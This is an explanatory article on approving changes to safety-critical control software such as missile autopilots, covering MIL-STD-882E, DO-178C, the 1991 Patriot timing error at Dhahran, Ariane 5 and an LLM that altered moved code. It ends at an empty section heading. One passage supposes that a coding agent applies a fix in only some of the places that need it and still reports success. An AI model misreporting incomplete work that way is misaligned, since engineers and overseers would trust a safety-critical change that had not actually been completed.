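# AI changes to missile software and other safety-critical control code

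## How missile control software works and how changes to it are approved

Control software is code that reads a machine's sensors and commands its motion or weapon in real time. It steers guided missiles, holds airliners on course and points the launchers of air-defence batteries. Engineers call software safety-critical when its failure can kill or injure people or destroy the system it runs. For most of its history, people wrote this code by hand or generated it with tools that follow fixed rules, and other people checked the result. Programmers now also have AI systems that write and edit code from a description in ordinary language, and can change a guidance routine as easily as a web page. Whether a bad edit reaches a weapon depends on the checks made before the code is installed.

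### The control loop

A guided missile flies by repeating a short cycle tens to hundreds of times a second. Gyroscopes measure how fast the missile is turning, accelerometers measure the forces on it, and in many designs a seeker in the nose (a small radar or an infrared camera) measures the direction to the target. The software combines these readings into an estimate of the position and motion of the missile and target. A guidance law uses this estimate to compute a command, usually a sideways acceleration. The autopilot converts the command into fin angles, motors move the fins to turn the missile, and the sensors take new readings. An interceptor, a missile built to hit another missile or an aircraft, may also take guidance from a radar on the ground, in which case the loop includes a second computer.

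The best-known guidance law, proportional navigation, fits on one line:

a = N × V × ω

Here a is the commanded sideways acceleration, V is the closing speed of missile and target, ω is the rate at which the line of sight to the target rotates, and N is a constant, usually between 3 and 5. The missile and target are on a collision course if the direction to the target stays fixed while the distance shrinks, so the missile steers to stop the rotation. With N at 4, a closing speed of 1,500 metres per second and a rotation of 0.01 radians per second, the commanded acceleration is 60 metres per second squared, or about six times gravity.

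The formula is easy to code and review, and most errors come from the numbers that go into it. Software can calculate ω by subtracting one direction reading from the next and dividing by the time between them. If the code assumes 10 milliseconds between readings but a busier processor takes 12, every value of ω and every command will be 20 per cent too large. If a rewritten routine returns ω in degrees per second where the old one used radians, the command will be 57 times too large and the fins will swing to their stops. Number formats can cause similar faults. A signed 16-bit integer runs from −32,768 to 32,767, and on most processors adding one to the highest value gives the lowest, so a command to turn hard right can become a command to turn hard left. A reviewer who read only the formula would miss all of these faults, because the formula itself is correct.

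A correct command can still cause a failure if it arrives late. At 1,500 metres per second, a command that arrives 10 milliseconds late is based on positions that are 15 metres out of date. An autopilot that corrects for where the nose pointed a moment ago can overshoot, swing back and overshoot again until the missile tumbles. The list of software failures published by the US Department of Defense (2023), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, includes executing the right function at the wrong time, in the wrong order or in the wrong state. A test on a desktop computer that only compares outputs with expected values can miss all of these faults.

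### The path of one change

Suppose flight trials show that a missile's seeker readings jitter more than the designers expected, and an engineer proposes to average each reading over more samples, a change of perhaps a dozen lines of code. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide for American military programmes, describes much of the process that this change should go through.

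The approval process begins with a change request to the configuration control board, which decides what enters the official version of the system. A safety engineer should sit on that board with the power to sign or refuse requests, and software safety staff must review every request that affects the system's software.

The next step is change impact analysis, in which analysts work out which other parts, hazards and tests the change affects. A filter that averages over more samples gives smoother readings but delays them. Engineers tuned the autopilot for the old delay, so the new filter can make it unstable even though nobody has edited the autopilot's code. Under the guide, analysts must establish whether a change creates a new hazard or adds a new cause to a known one, and they may have to reopen risks that an official accepted years ago. To do this, they depend on records that should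 trace each safety requirement back to the hazard it guards against and forward to the design, the code and the test. Where those records are missing, analysts have to guess, and a short edit like the filter change gives them few clues because it doesn't mention the autopilot.

The engineer then writes the code. If the software falls under the strictest level of checking, safety analysts check that the timing and sequence are correct and that the code handles inputs outside the normal range. They also look for dead code, functions that nobody asked for, and any way that two processes could corrupt the same data or freeze the controls by each waiting for the other.

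Independent reviewers, who did not write the change and do not report to those who did, should do some of this work. The guide includes an independent review of the safety requirements, but only when the customer or the contract calls for it. No level of rigour requires the review by default. Whether it happens, and how independent it is, therefore depends partly on what the government paid for.

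Testing is the main form of verification, which means checking that software meets its specification, the precise statement of what it must do and under what conditions. Joint Services Software Safety Authorities call for tests to show that a function finishes within its allotted time and in its proper sequence, does nothing undocumented, and behaves correctly under abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. Testers also run regression tests, repeating earlier tests to see whether anything that worked has broken. For the averaging filter, the regression test most likely to matter is the autopilot's. If a team reran only the filter's own tests, those tests would pass and show smoother readings, but the team could miss a problem in the autopilot.

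Engineers next run hardware-in-the-loop simulations, in which they load the software into the real flight computer, often with a real seeker or real fin motors attached. A simulator computes the missile's flight and supplies the signals that the sensors would produce in the air. These tests expose timing faults that a desktop run hides, because the real processor has to meet its deadlines. However, they cover only the targets, weather and noise that someone has modeled. Flight tests don't have this limit, but they are few because each shot normally uses up a missile and often a target as well. In operational tests, the troops who will use the weapon try it out. These tests are part of validation, which means checking that the specified system does what its users need in real conditions.

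Before release, safety staff write up the risk that remains, an official with the right authority accepts it, and the team updates the hazard records. The whole process can take far longer than the edit did, and crews keep firing missiles with jittery seekers until the fix is released. Under the guide, the customer and developer may agree to drop tasks from the list. The guide's example of a justification is a programme that reviews only its safety-critical requirements because it has a great many safety requirements and a tight schedule and budget.

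### How MIL-STD-882E sets the amount of checking

How much of this work a programme must do depends on the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, the American military standard for system safety. The standard dates from 2012, and the current edition is Change 1, of 27 September 2023, which GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists as active. According to Hales's *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (2023), Change 1 added wording on harm to civilians, updated references and tightened contract language. Her list includes no change to the software tables, so the 2012 tables appear to stand.

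Engineers rate a hardware hazard by its severity and its probability. They can measure how often a type of valve fails by observing thousands of them. New code has no such history and does not wear out. It fails when it meets conditions that trigger a fault, and nobody knows in advance how often that will happen. The standard therefore replaces probability with how much control the software has over the hardware. Severity ranges from catastrophic (a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant damage to the environment, or a loss of $10 million or more) to negligible. Control ranges from software that acts alone to software with no bearing on safety. Each combination of severity and control has a software criticality index, with 1 being the most demanding.

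| Degree of software control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nothing can detect a fault and step in before harm occurs | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: independent safety mechanisms, or an operator, have time to act | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant: several independent safeguards cover each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential: the software only informs an operator's decisions | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
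| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A missile autopilot belongs in the top row if no human can override it in time and no separate mechanism catches its errors. If it turned the missile towards the launch crew, people would die, so the severity is catastrophic and the index is 1. The programme must then analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth, safety-specific tests. At index 2, the minimum no longer includes code analysis, and at index 4 it includes only the safety tests.

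How much checking the software gets therefore depends heavily on whether its safeguards are judged independent. Suppose a designer adds backup computers and argues that the autopilot now belongs in the redundant row. The index moves from 1 to the less demanding 2, which does not require line-by-line analysis of the code. But if the backups run the same code, one wrong unit conversion disables all the computers together. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one fault defeats two supposedly separate safeguards. A programme that misjudged the independence of its backups would have a weak safeguard and would also check the code behind it less thoroughly.

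The standard also does not forbid a programme from skipping the work. If the tasks for index 1 are incomplete, the programme must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager then chooses between paying for the tasks and preparing a formal acceptance of high risk, to which a representative of the weapon's users must agree. The missile can therefore go into service without the full checks, but only with a signed record that the risk was accepted.

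The standard covers unintended death, injury and damage, and it defines a safety-critical function as one whose failure directly results in a serious mishap. A missile striking its own crew clearly qualifies as a mishap. An interceptor failing to stop an incoming warhead is a harder case, because the enemy's warhead causes the deaths. On a narrow reading, a programme could classify that failure as poor performance and check the code less strictly, even though people would die in either case.

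Engineers who work with MIL-STD-882E have found that it lacks detail in places. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), a paper on borrowing from the car industry's safety standard, criticizes the military standard for defining few specific measures for reducing risks of a given grade. Hales reported that a Pentagon working group began looking for gaps in May 2023 and that the planned steps included drafting a successor, MIL-STD-882F.

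### DO-178C and the qualification of tools

Civil aviation's counterpart is DO-178C. The industry bodies RTCA and EUROCAE developed it, and American and European regulators accept it as a basis for certifying aircraft software. The standard sorts software by the worst effect its failure could have, from level A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E (no effect on safety).

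The level determines, among other things, how thoroughly the tests must exercise the structure of the code. At level C the tests must execute every statement. At level B they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose an airliner's thrust reversers may open only if the wheels are on the ground, the speed is within limits and the pilot has pulled the lever. Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough: one with all three conditions true, and three that each make a different condition false.

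Coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercised, so it cannot reveal a requirement that nobody wrote. If the reversers should also stay shut during an engine fire and the specification omits this, the tests can cover every condition in the code and still pass. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that code meets its specification for every input the specification covers, also cannot detect a missing requirement.

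DO-178C also has rules for the tools that developers use. If a tool replaces or shortens a step that the guidance requires, and nobody checks the tool's output, the developer must first qualify the tool, which means producing evidence that it does that job reliably. Qualification is needed because a faulty code generator can introduce errors into the aircraft's software, and a faulty checking tool can miss errors that are already there. Code generators need the strongest evidence. If a generator's unchecked output becomes level A software, the evidence has to be about as strong as for level A software itself.

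An AI system built on a large language model is a poor candidate for qualification because its makers cannot specify the correct output for every request, the same request may produce different code on different days, and vendors replace their models often. The workable alternative is to leave the tool unqualified and check everything it writes. This is much harder to defend if the same tool also writes the tests or carries out the review. The developer is then relying on unchecked output, and one misreading of a requirement can end up in both the code and the test that should have caught it.

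In a small experiment reported in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Umer (2025) asked five chatbots for C++ code that computes checksums, short values that let one computer detect whether data from another arrived intact. He asked for full compliance with MISRA C++, a set of coding rules for critical systems of the kind that DO-178C calls for. All five programs broke the rules, between 13 and 67 times each, and one did not compile. Of the 155 violations, 44 were implicit conversions between signed and unsigned numbers, a type of error that can reverse a steering command from hard right to hard left.

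These programs were short, and vendors have since replaced the models that wrote them. Some of the violations were harmless, including 12 of ChatGPT's 18, which came from a single line of test data. The more lasting result is that an independent rule-checking program found the violations automatically. When Umer showed ChatGPT one of its errors and the rule it broke, ChatGPT corrected the line.

### Coding agents and weapons software

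A coding agent is an AI system that reads, edits, runs and tests code over many steps with little human input. A programmer gives it a goal, such as "reduce the jitter in the seeker readings". The agent searches the existing files, changes some of them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass or it stops without succeeding. According to the National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), AI tools have progressed from writing short fragments of code to writing nearly complete applications, and they can also write test suites, review code for defects and look for the causes of failures.

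The risk depends heavily on the human's role. Some tools only suggest code, and the programmer accepts, alters or rejects each fragment while writing, so he or she is still largely the author. Other tools edit the code themselves and leave a human to merge the finished change into the official version. That human is a reviewer, perhaps of hundreds of lines in files he or she has never opened. An agent may also have permission to both edit and deploy, so that its change goes into operation before anyone has read it. This should be impossible on a weapons programme that follows the joint-services guide, because the control board has to approve the change first. But the board's approval ensures that someone has read the change only if reading it is part of the approval process.

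The averaging filter's effect on the autopilot can go unnoticed even when a human merges the change. An agent could write the filter correctly, write sensible tests for it and pass them all. Unless the specification or an existing test limits delay, nothing in that process would prompt the agent to check the autopilot. An engineer might miss the effect too, but agents add to the risk, partly because they can produce such changes faster than impact analysts can examine them.

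The National Academies committee expected human review and code-level analysis to remain essential, partly because AI tools had produced flawed code. In one study, for example, about 40 per cent of the code from GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, had security weaknesses. That evidence is ageing, and it concerns security rather than control. The committee's other reason seems stronger. Somebody still has to decide what the software should do, and requirements in ordinary language are often imprecise, so code can satisfy them and still behave in ways nobody wanted. A better model may generate better questions about a vague requirement, but it has no access to a delay limit that nobody wrote down. The committee declined to recommend how defence programmes should use AI, partly because the technology was changing too fast for specific advice to last.

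The Pentagon is seeking AI coding tools for its developers through a call for solutions, CDAO_26-01. Tapley's *When AI Writes Code, Who Governs the Dependencies?* describes some of the terms on the blog of Sonatype, which sells software-security products and so has an interest in the matter. The tools must be authorised at Impact Level 5, a security grade for cloud services that handle sensitive but unclassified defence data. Desired features include operation on networks cut off from the internet and a way to trace which code an AI produced. These terms help protect source code from unauthorised access. They do not address whether an autopilot is stable, and a purchase on these terms would not show that anyone had used AI on guidance code. DoD Directive 3000.09 separately covers autonomy in the weapons themselves.

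To trace a weapon failure to AI-written code, an investigator needs an account of the accident that identifies the faulty lines and a record of who or what wrote them. Militaries often keep such accounts secret, and the record of authorship may never have existed, since a programmer can accept an AI suggestion without marking it. By Tapley's account, the Pentagon's call treats attribution as desirable but not as part of the baseline. As long as programmes don't record authorship, the number of failures publicly traced to AI will be a poor guide to how often AI-written code has failed.

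## The Patriot failure at Dhahran, 1991: a correction made in only part of the code

At about 8:30 pm on 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a warehouse near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, where the US Army was housing soldiers. It killed 28 of them and injured about 100. According to *Casualty management* (1999), a medical paper on the attack, the missile caused more than a third of all deaths among US soldiers in the war. Thirteen of the dead belonged to a reserve unit that purified water (Kozaryn, *Scud Alert*, 2001).

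Patriot batteries, each a group of interceptor launchers with its own radar and control computer, defended the area. The Department of Defense's *Iraq's Use of Scuds During Operation Desert Storm* reports that two batteries were in range of this Scud. One was out of service, and the other was running but never fired. Officers at first suggested that the Scud had broken up or tumbled, so it no longer fitted the pattern the system was meant to engage. By May, Army investigators were blaming the computer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*.

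The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, then checked the Army's explanation against the software, and its report *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) confirmed it. The computer at Alpha Battery, which did not fire at the Scud, had run for over 100 hours without a restart. A small timing error had grown with every hour, until the radar was looking for the Scud in the wrong place.

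GAO's account focuses on the age of the code and the computer. The computer scientist Robert Skeel wrote in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, a 1992 letter to *SIAM News*, that programmers had already changed the software to improve the faulty calculation, but only in some of the places where the program used it.

### The range gate and the clock

A Patriot radar begins by searching with its whole beam. When it detects an object that looks like a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be at the next look and processes only the radar returns from a small region around that point, called the range gate. If the object appears in the range gate, the computer confirms that it is a Scud and keeps tracking it; otherwise, it discards the detection as a false alarm.

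The prediction multiplies the target's velocity by the time since the last detection, so an error in time becomes an error in distance. In GAO's figures, a 20 per cent shift of the gate is about 55 metres, so the gate is roughly 275 metres across. Patriot officials told GAO that the system loses a Scud once the gate has shifted by 50 per cent, or about 137 metres, which puts the target at the gate's edge. A Scud covers that distance in about seven hundredths of a second, so even a small timing error could make the system lose it.

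The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the system started, as a whole number. To get seconds, the program multiplied the count by 0.1. Binary arithmetic cannot represent 0.1 exactly, just as decimal arithmetic cannot represent one third exactly. The digits run 0.000110011001100 and so on without end, and the computer's registers, the small stores in which it does its arithmetic, held only 24 bits. Skeel worked out that the errors GAO reported fit a value of 0.1 cut off after 23 binary digits:

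stored value = 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰) ≈ 0.0999999046

error per tick ≈ 0.000000095 seconds

This is less than a ten-millionth of a second per tick. But in 100 hours the clock ticks 3.6 million times, and the lost time adds up:

3,600,000 × 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.3433 seconds

GAO's table converts this third of a second into a shift of 687 metres, which implies a Scud flying at 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere GAO gives the speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 metres per second, which would make the shift about 575 metres. At either speed, the Scud was far outside the gate.

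### Why the error should have cancelled

Skeel noticed that this explanation is incomplete. To predict where a missile will be, the computer uses the time between two radar pulses, not the time since it was switched on. It calculates that interval by subtracting one clock time from another. If both times are too small by nearly the same amount, the subtraction removes nearly all of the error.

Take two pulses one second apart, after 100 hours of running. The clock reads 3,600,000 ticks at the first pulse and 3,600,010 at the second. With the old conversion, the program computes:

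first pulse: 359,999.656677 seconds

second pulse: 360,000.656676 seconds

elapsed time: 0.999999 seconds

The elapsed time is short by about a millionth of a second. In that time a Scud moves about 2 millimetres.

Now suppose that the program converts the second time with a new, accurate routine and the first time with the old one:

first pulse, old conversion: 359,999.6567 seconds

second pulse, new conversion: 360,001.0000 seconds

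elapsed time: 1.3433 seconds

The computer now places the gate where the Scud would be after 1.34 seconds of flight, though only one second has passed, so the gate is 687 metres too far along the path. The table compares the two versions as the system keeps running, again for pulses one second apart.

| Hours since restart | Error in converted time (seconds) | Gate error with the old conversion for both pulses | Gate error with old and new conversions mixed |
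|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 2 mm | 7 m |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 2 mm | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 2 mm | 137 m |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 2 mm | 330 m |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 2 mm | 494 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 2 mm | 687 m |

The timing errors and the distances in the last column come from GAO, which attributed them to the system's long running time and the limits of 24-bit arithmetic. Only Skeel mentions a partial correction. He wrote that programmers had modified the 20-year-old software several times for the Gulf, because it was not designed to track anything as fast as a ballistic missile. One modification added a subroutine that converted clock time more accurately. The program needed to call it in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert the call in all of them.

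Skeel credits his account only to unspecified "further inquiries" and names no sources. GAO's staff examined the tracking programs, down to selected machine instructions, and did not report a half-finished change, although a short report for Congress might well have left one out. *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016), a student paper that reconstructs the failure, takes its account of the change from Skeel, so it is not independent evidence.

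The arithmetic is the stronger evidence for Skeel's explanation. Two weeks before the strike, the Israeli military had recorded a gate shift of 20 per cent after eight hours of running. If the program had converted both times in the same way, the shift would have been millimetres. The program must therefore have compared a truncated time with one that did not carry the same error, or used the time since start-up in some other way that let the error affect the gate. A partly installed correction would cause such a mismatch. Other causes are possible, but nobody appears to have published a better explanation.

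Skeel's account also answers Martyn Thomas's question of why a system would need to keep time over 100 hours to work out how far away a missile is (reported in Ladkin, 2015, *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*). Ladkin concluded that either a better number format or a shorter measure of time would have prevented the error. If Skeel is right, the old software had neither and still calculated elapsed time well enough, because it made the same mistake everywhere.

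As its programmers intended, the new routine made clock times more accurate, by a third of a second after 100 hours. But the elapsed time that the radar needed became 360,000 times less accurate. The old program relied on all its clock times having the same error, so correcting half of the calculation was worse than correcting all of it or none. A programmer who saw the inaccuracy only as a defect had no reason to preserve it.

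The Army still had reason to change the software. The modifications as a group were meant to let Patriot engage Scuds at all, and a battery with consistent clock errors and no other changes might have missed this Scud for a different reason. A safer version of this correction would have subtracted the raw counts before converting them to seconds. The difference would have been exactly 10 ticks, and converting 10 ticks with the old value of 0.1 gives an error of about a millionth of a second however long the system has run. Saǧlam proposes a version of this, in which the program keeps time in tenths of a second throughout and rescales the velocity to match. He concedes that it would mean rewriting the most important calculation in the range gate, which is a bigger job than adding a subroutine.

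### The two weeks before the strike

The Patriot's designers had expected a battery to fight in Europe, where it would stay in one place for only a few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf, crews defended the same airfields and cities from fixed positions for weeks. The fault took 20 hours to become serious, so it would rarely have mattered in the war the designers planned for.

The error was also hard for the Americans to detect. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders declined to attach portable ones because they feared they would shut the system down. Israeli commanders did attach them, and on 11 February the Army's Patriot Project Office in Alabama received their data, which showed the 20 per cent shift after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so it would reach 50 per cent after 20 hours, when the battery loses its target. GAO found that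 Army officials had not used the data to calculate this limit. The officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that other crews did not run their systems continuously for eight hours or more.

The office corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. The partial correction that Skeel described must have come earlier, because the new version had not reached Dhahran when the Scud struck. On 21 February the office told users that very long run times could shift the range gate and that a software change was on its way, but it did not specify how many hours counted as very long.

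An exact limit on running time would have been enough to prevent the failure. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Crews usually shut the computers down briefly after several hours, according to Stars and Stripes (1991), but they didn't know that skipping the shutdown could harm tracking. On 11 February, the office could have told crews to restart every eight hours, which would have kept the shift to 20 per cent or less without any change to the code. A battery is blind while it restarts, but Saǧlam suggests that batteries in the same battalion could take turns.

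People in the programme seem to have considered the fault minor. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) described an internal memo of 20 February that listed the correction among several other software improvements. The programme office later said it had given the change "no significance" because it had seen no related tracking problems before. Yet by the date of the memo it had held the Israeli recordings for nine days. A shift of 20 per cent had not made any battery lose a Scud, and the office was apparently reassured by this when it could have projected the trend forward.

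According to Saǧlam, who draws on reporting in *Aviation Week*, the tapes with the new software left a US air base on 23 February and reached Riyadh the next day. They did not have the highest delivery priority. They reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the strike. Army officials told GAO that the delay came from arranging air and ground transport in wartime.

Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, blames the distance between the soldiers who used the Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software. He argues that a better organisational culture and structure in the Army could not have prevented the failure. His explanation fits the original design, whose engineers had not planned for crews who would leave the system running for days, better than it fits the events of February 1991. The Army's own Project Office had the Israeli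 figures and was already writing to the crews, and it could have added "restart every eight hours" to the message without the contractor.

These dates also support the case for fast updates. The office took five days to confirm the fault and release a correction, which then took ten days to reach Dhahran. If the programmers had finished two days sooner, with no other change to the schedule, the software would have arrived on 24 February, in time to install it before the attack. A tool that shortened the coding would therefore have been useful. But delivery took longer than the coding, and the tapes spent most of that delivery time in the United States.

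The Army modified the Patriot's software six times during the conflict, and each installation shut a battery down for at least one to two hours. On 16 February, a Scud fell into the harbour at Al Jubayl, about 500 feet from ammunition stored on a pier, while the battery there was down for maintenance. The Department of Defense didn't specify the type of maintenance in its account, so it may not have been a software update, but the incident shows the risk of taking a battery out of service.

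If the new software had arrived in time, it would have removed the fault that left the barracks with no working defence, and Alpha Battery would have had a chance to fire. An interceptor might still have missed, so nobody can say how many of the 28 soldiers would have survived. Saǧlam cites a separate GAO review that found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about nine per cent of Patriot engagements during the war. The true rate may have been higher, since the Army recorded so little data.

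Colonel David Heebner, who commanded the US Patriot crews in Israel, said that wartime changes took two weeks when they would normally have taken two years, according to Saǧlam. At the normal pace, the batteries would have fought the whole war with the software they brought with them. But faster work has its own risks. People in a hurry can make mistakes such as leaving out a subroutine call, although neither Skeel nor GAO shows that haste caused this one.

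### What a reviewer of the edited routine could have noticed

A reviewer who received only the new conversion routine, before the Army installed it, could have checked its arithmetic and compared its results with the true times for a range of clock counts. The routine would have passed and been more accurate than the one it replaced, so the reviewer would have had every reason to approve it.

A list of all the changed lines would help a little more, because it would also show each place where the programmer had inserted a call to the routine. It would not show the places where the programmer had forgotten to, since those lines had not changed. Code review tools normally show a change this way, with a few lines of context around each edit. To find the missed places, a reviewer has to search the rest of the program for code that converts clock time. This search is the core of change impact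 analysis, and in the Patriot's case it would have been slow. The program was in assembly language, which spells out individual machine instructions, and Saǧlam puts its length at over a million lines. If the old conversion was a bare multiplication repeated wherever the program needed it, it may not have had a name to search for.

A coding agent that received only the routine would be in the same position as the human reviewer. With access to the whole program, it might do better than the programmers of 1990, because finding every instruction that multiplies a clock count by a stored value of 0.1 is tedious for people but not for a machine. However, a request to make the clock conversion more accurate doesn't mention elapsed time, just as a request for smoother seeker readings doesn't mention the autopilot. An agent could therefore call the new routine in only some of the places that need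 it and still report success.

Tests would probably have missed the fault. When a simulation begins with a fresh start-up, the clock is near zero, and the old and new conversions give almost the same result. After a simulated minute, the mixed version would misplace the gate by about 11 centimetres. After an hour, the error would be 7 metres in a gate 275 metres wide, and the simulated Scud would still be close to the middle. To expose the fault, a tester would have to leave the system running for most of a day or, much more quickly, set the clock to 3.6 million ticks before the simulation begins. GAO reports that the Army had run an endurance test by September 1991.

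A tester is unlikely to choose 3.6 million ticks unless a requirement calls for it. Ladkin observes that GAO does not say whether the Patriot's requirements set any limit on running time. They could have specified that the elapsed time between two pulses must equal one tenth of the difference between their clock counts, within a set tolerance, for as long as the system may run. A tester could have used this requirement to decide which value to check and how high to set the clock, and a reviewer would have had a reason to look at both halves of the subtraction. A proof would need the same requirement.

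## Moving old code: the Ariane 5 failure and AI rewrites of existing programs

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European satellite launcher, veered off course about 37 seconds after its main engine ignited, broke up and exploded. Unlike the Patriot's programmers, who had changed their clock conversion in only part of the code, Ariane 5's engineers had hardly changed their guidance software. It had worked on the previous rocket, Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 flew differently. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, the report of the inquiry board chaired by Lions (1996), traced the loss to the conversion of one number from a large format to a small one.

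Programmers now use AI systems to move old code between files or programming languages. The new version is meant to behave exactly like the old one. Ariane 5 is a useful case for judging such work because the rocket was lost even though its software behaved like the old version.

### How working code destroyed a new rocket

Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference units that calculated the rocket's orientation and speed. Each had its own gyroscopes, accelerometers and computer. One unit was active, and the other ran at the same time as a backup. The main computer used the active unit's data to swivel the engine nozzles and would switch to the backup if the active unit failed.

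Before a launch, a function in each unit aligned it by finding which way was down and which way was north. The calculation only makes sense for a rocket standing still, but it kept running for about the first 40 seconds of flight, when its results were meaningless. Engineers had arranged this over ten years earlier for Ariane 4, so that if someone stopped the countdown in its last few seconds, the crew could restart it without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature. The board presumed that the engineers had kept the function because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

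One result of the alignment, the horizontal bias, depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. The program calculated it as a 64-bit floating-point number, which can hold very large values, and then converted it to a 16-bit integer, which has a maximum of 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. If the bias grew in proportion, a value of 7,000 on Ariane 4 would have been 35,000 on Ariane 5 at the same point in the flight. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the bias exceeded the maximum and the conversion raised an exception, a signal that the processor could not carry out an instruction.

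Programmers had foreseen this kind of error. They had analysed every operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables at risk in conversions. They protected four, so that an oversized value would not stop the computer. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent. They reasoned that these three either had physical limits or a large margin of safety. The board found no sign that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data. It also found no justification for the decision in the source code, and the volume of other documents made the assumption hard for an outside reviewer to find.

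The exception occurred about ten seconds before the alignment function was due to switch itself off. It would not have destroyed the rocket on its own. The specification required a unit that met any exception to report it, save a record and shut down its processor. Shutting down makes sense if a component has broken, because the backup probably still works. But the backup ran identical software and measured the same flight, so it had shut down for the same reason about a twentieth of a second earlier, which made this a common-mode failure. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not happened, the rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the air tore the boosters loose.

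### Why the tests missed it

The supplier had tested the units thoroughly for conditions such as vibration, but never with the flight path of Ariane 5. The project partners had agreed to leave that flight path out of the units' specification, so a unit could pass a test against the specification even though it was bound to fail in flight.

The engineers had another opportunity to find the fault in the simulations of the whole flight. They originally planned to include the real units and feed them artificial sensor signals. In 1992 they decided to use software models instead, arguing, among other things, that the units had already been qualified separately and that the artificial signals would not be precise enough. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought it risky to assume that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment. After the accident, investigators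 ran the units' software with the actual flight path, and the software failed in the same way.

Years of successful flights were good evidence that the software worked on Ariane 4, but little evidence that it would work on Ariane 5, which would give it numbers five times as large. Change impact analysis normally starts from an edit to the code, but here it had to start from the change of rocket. The same applies to a missile that gets a stronger motor and keeps its old autopilot. Leaving software unchanged can be as risky as changing it, and it is easier to approve because there is no edit to review.

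### One line in three languages

The horizontal bias conversion also shows what can go wrong when code is translated from one programming language to another. Ariane's programmers wrote in Ada, a language designed for the US military. Many other control programs are in C, and Rust is a newer language that prevents many of C's memory errors. All three languages can convert a floating-point number, x, to a 16-bit integer, n, in one short line.

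| Language | Code | Result for 100.7 | Result for 40,000.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | `n := Integer_16 (x);` | 101 | An exception |
| C | `n = (int16_t) x;` | 100 | Undefined |
| Rust | `n = x as i16;` | 100 | 32,767 |

Ada rounds 100.7 to the nearest whole number, while C and Rust drop the fraction. The answers differ when the fraction is one half or more, so a test with a few ordinary values would probably reveal the difference. The results for 40,000.0 differ far more, but a test reveals that only if it includes a number above 32,767.

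In Ada, the conversion raises an exception unless the programmer has switched off the check, and what happens next depends on how the program handles the exception. The C standard places no requirement on the result. Many C programs produce −25,536 because the processor keeps only the lowest 16 bits of 40,000, but the result can change with the compiler or its settings. Rust's `as` gives the nearest value that fits and continues without a warning.

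If the number is a steering command, the Rust version produces about 82 per cent of the commanded turn, while the C version usually produces a turn in the opposite direction. On Ariane 5, the Rust version would probably have saved the rocket, because nothing needed the horizontal bias after lift-off. No rule for translating this line is safe in every program, because the translator has to know what the number is for and how large it can get, and the line doesn't include that information.

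### A changed word in moved code

Moving code can alter a program even when the language stays the same. In 2025, programmers at the software company sketch.dev used a large language model to reorganise some code. *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the model changed "break" to "continue" while moving a block of code from one file to another.

Both words control loops, which are instructions that a program repeats. "Break" leaves the loop, and "continue" skips to the next repetition. The original code recorded an error and left the loop. The altered code recorded the error and tried again, hitting the same error each time until it crashed the service.

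People usually move code by cutting and pasting it, which leaves the text unchanged. A language model often regenerates the block word by word in the new file, and any word can come out differently. The altered line is still valid code and looks natural, so a compiler accepts it and a reader may too.

The programmers reviewed the change and missed the error. flyingpenguin's *Let AI Dangle* quotes them partly blaming the way their tools display moved code. Git, the system that most programmers use to track changes, can detect a file that has moved, but not a block that has moved between files. It shows the old block as deleted lines and the new one as added lines, so a reviewer has to compare the two by eye to find one different word. The programmers added that they had run into similar errors long before language models existed.

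This fault has two easy remedies. If the agent has a cut-and-paste command, it doesn't have to write the block again. A simple program can also compare the deleted block with the added one and show only the differences, which here would have been a single word. Neither remedy works for a translation into another programming language, where every line is supposed to change.

### The Bun port

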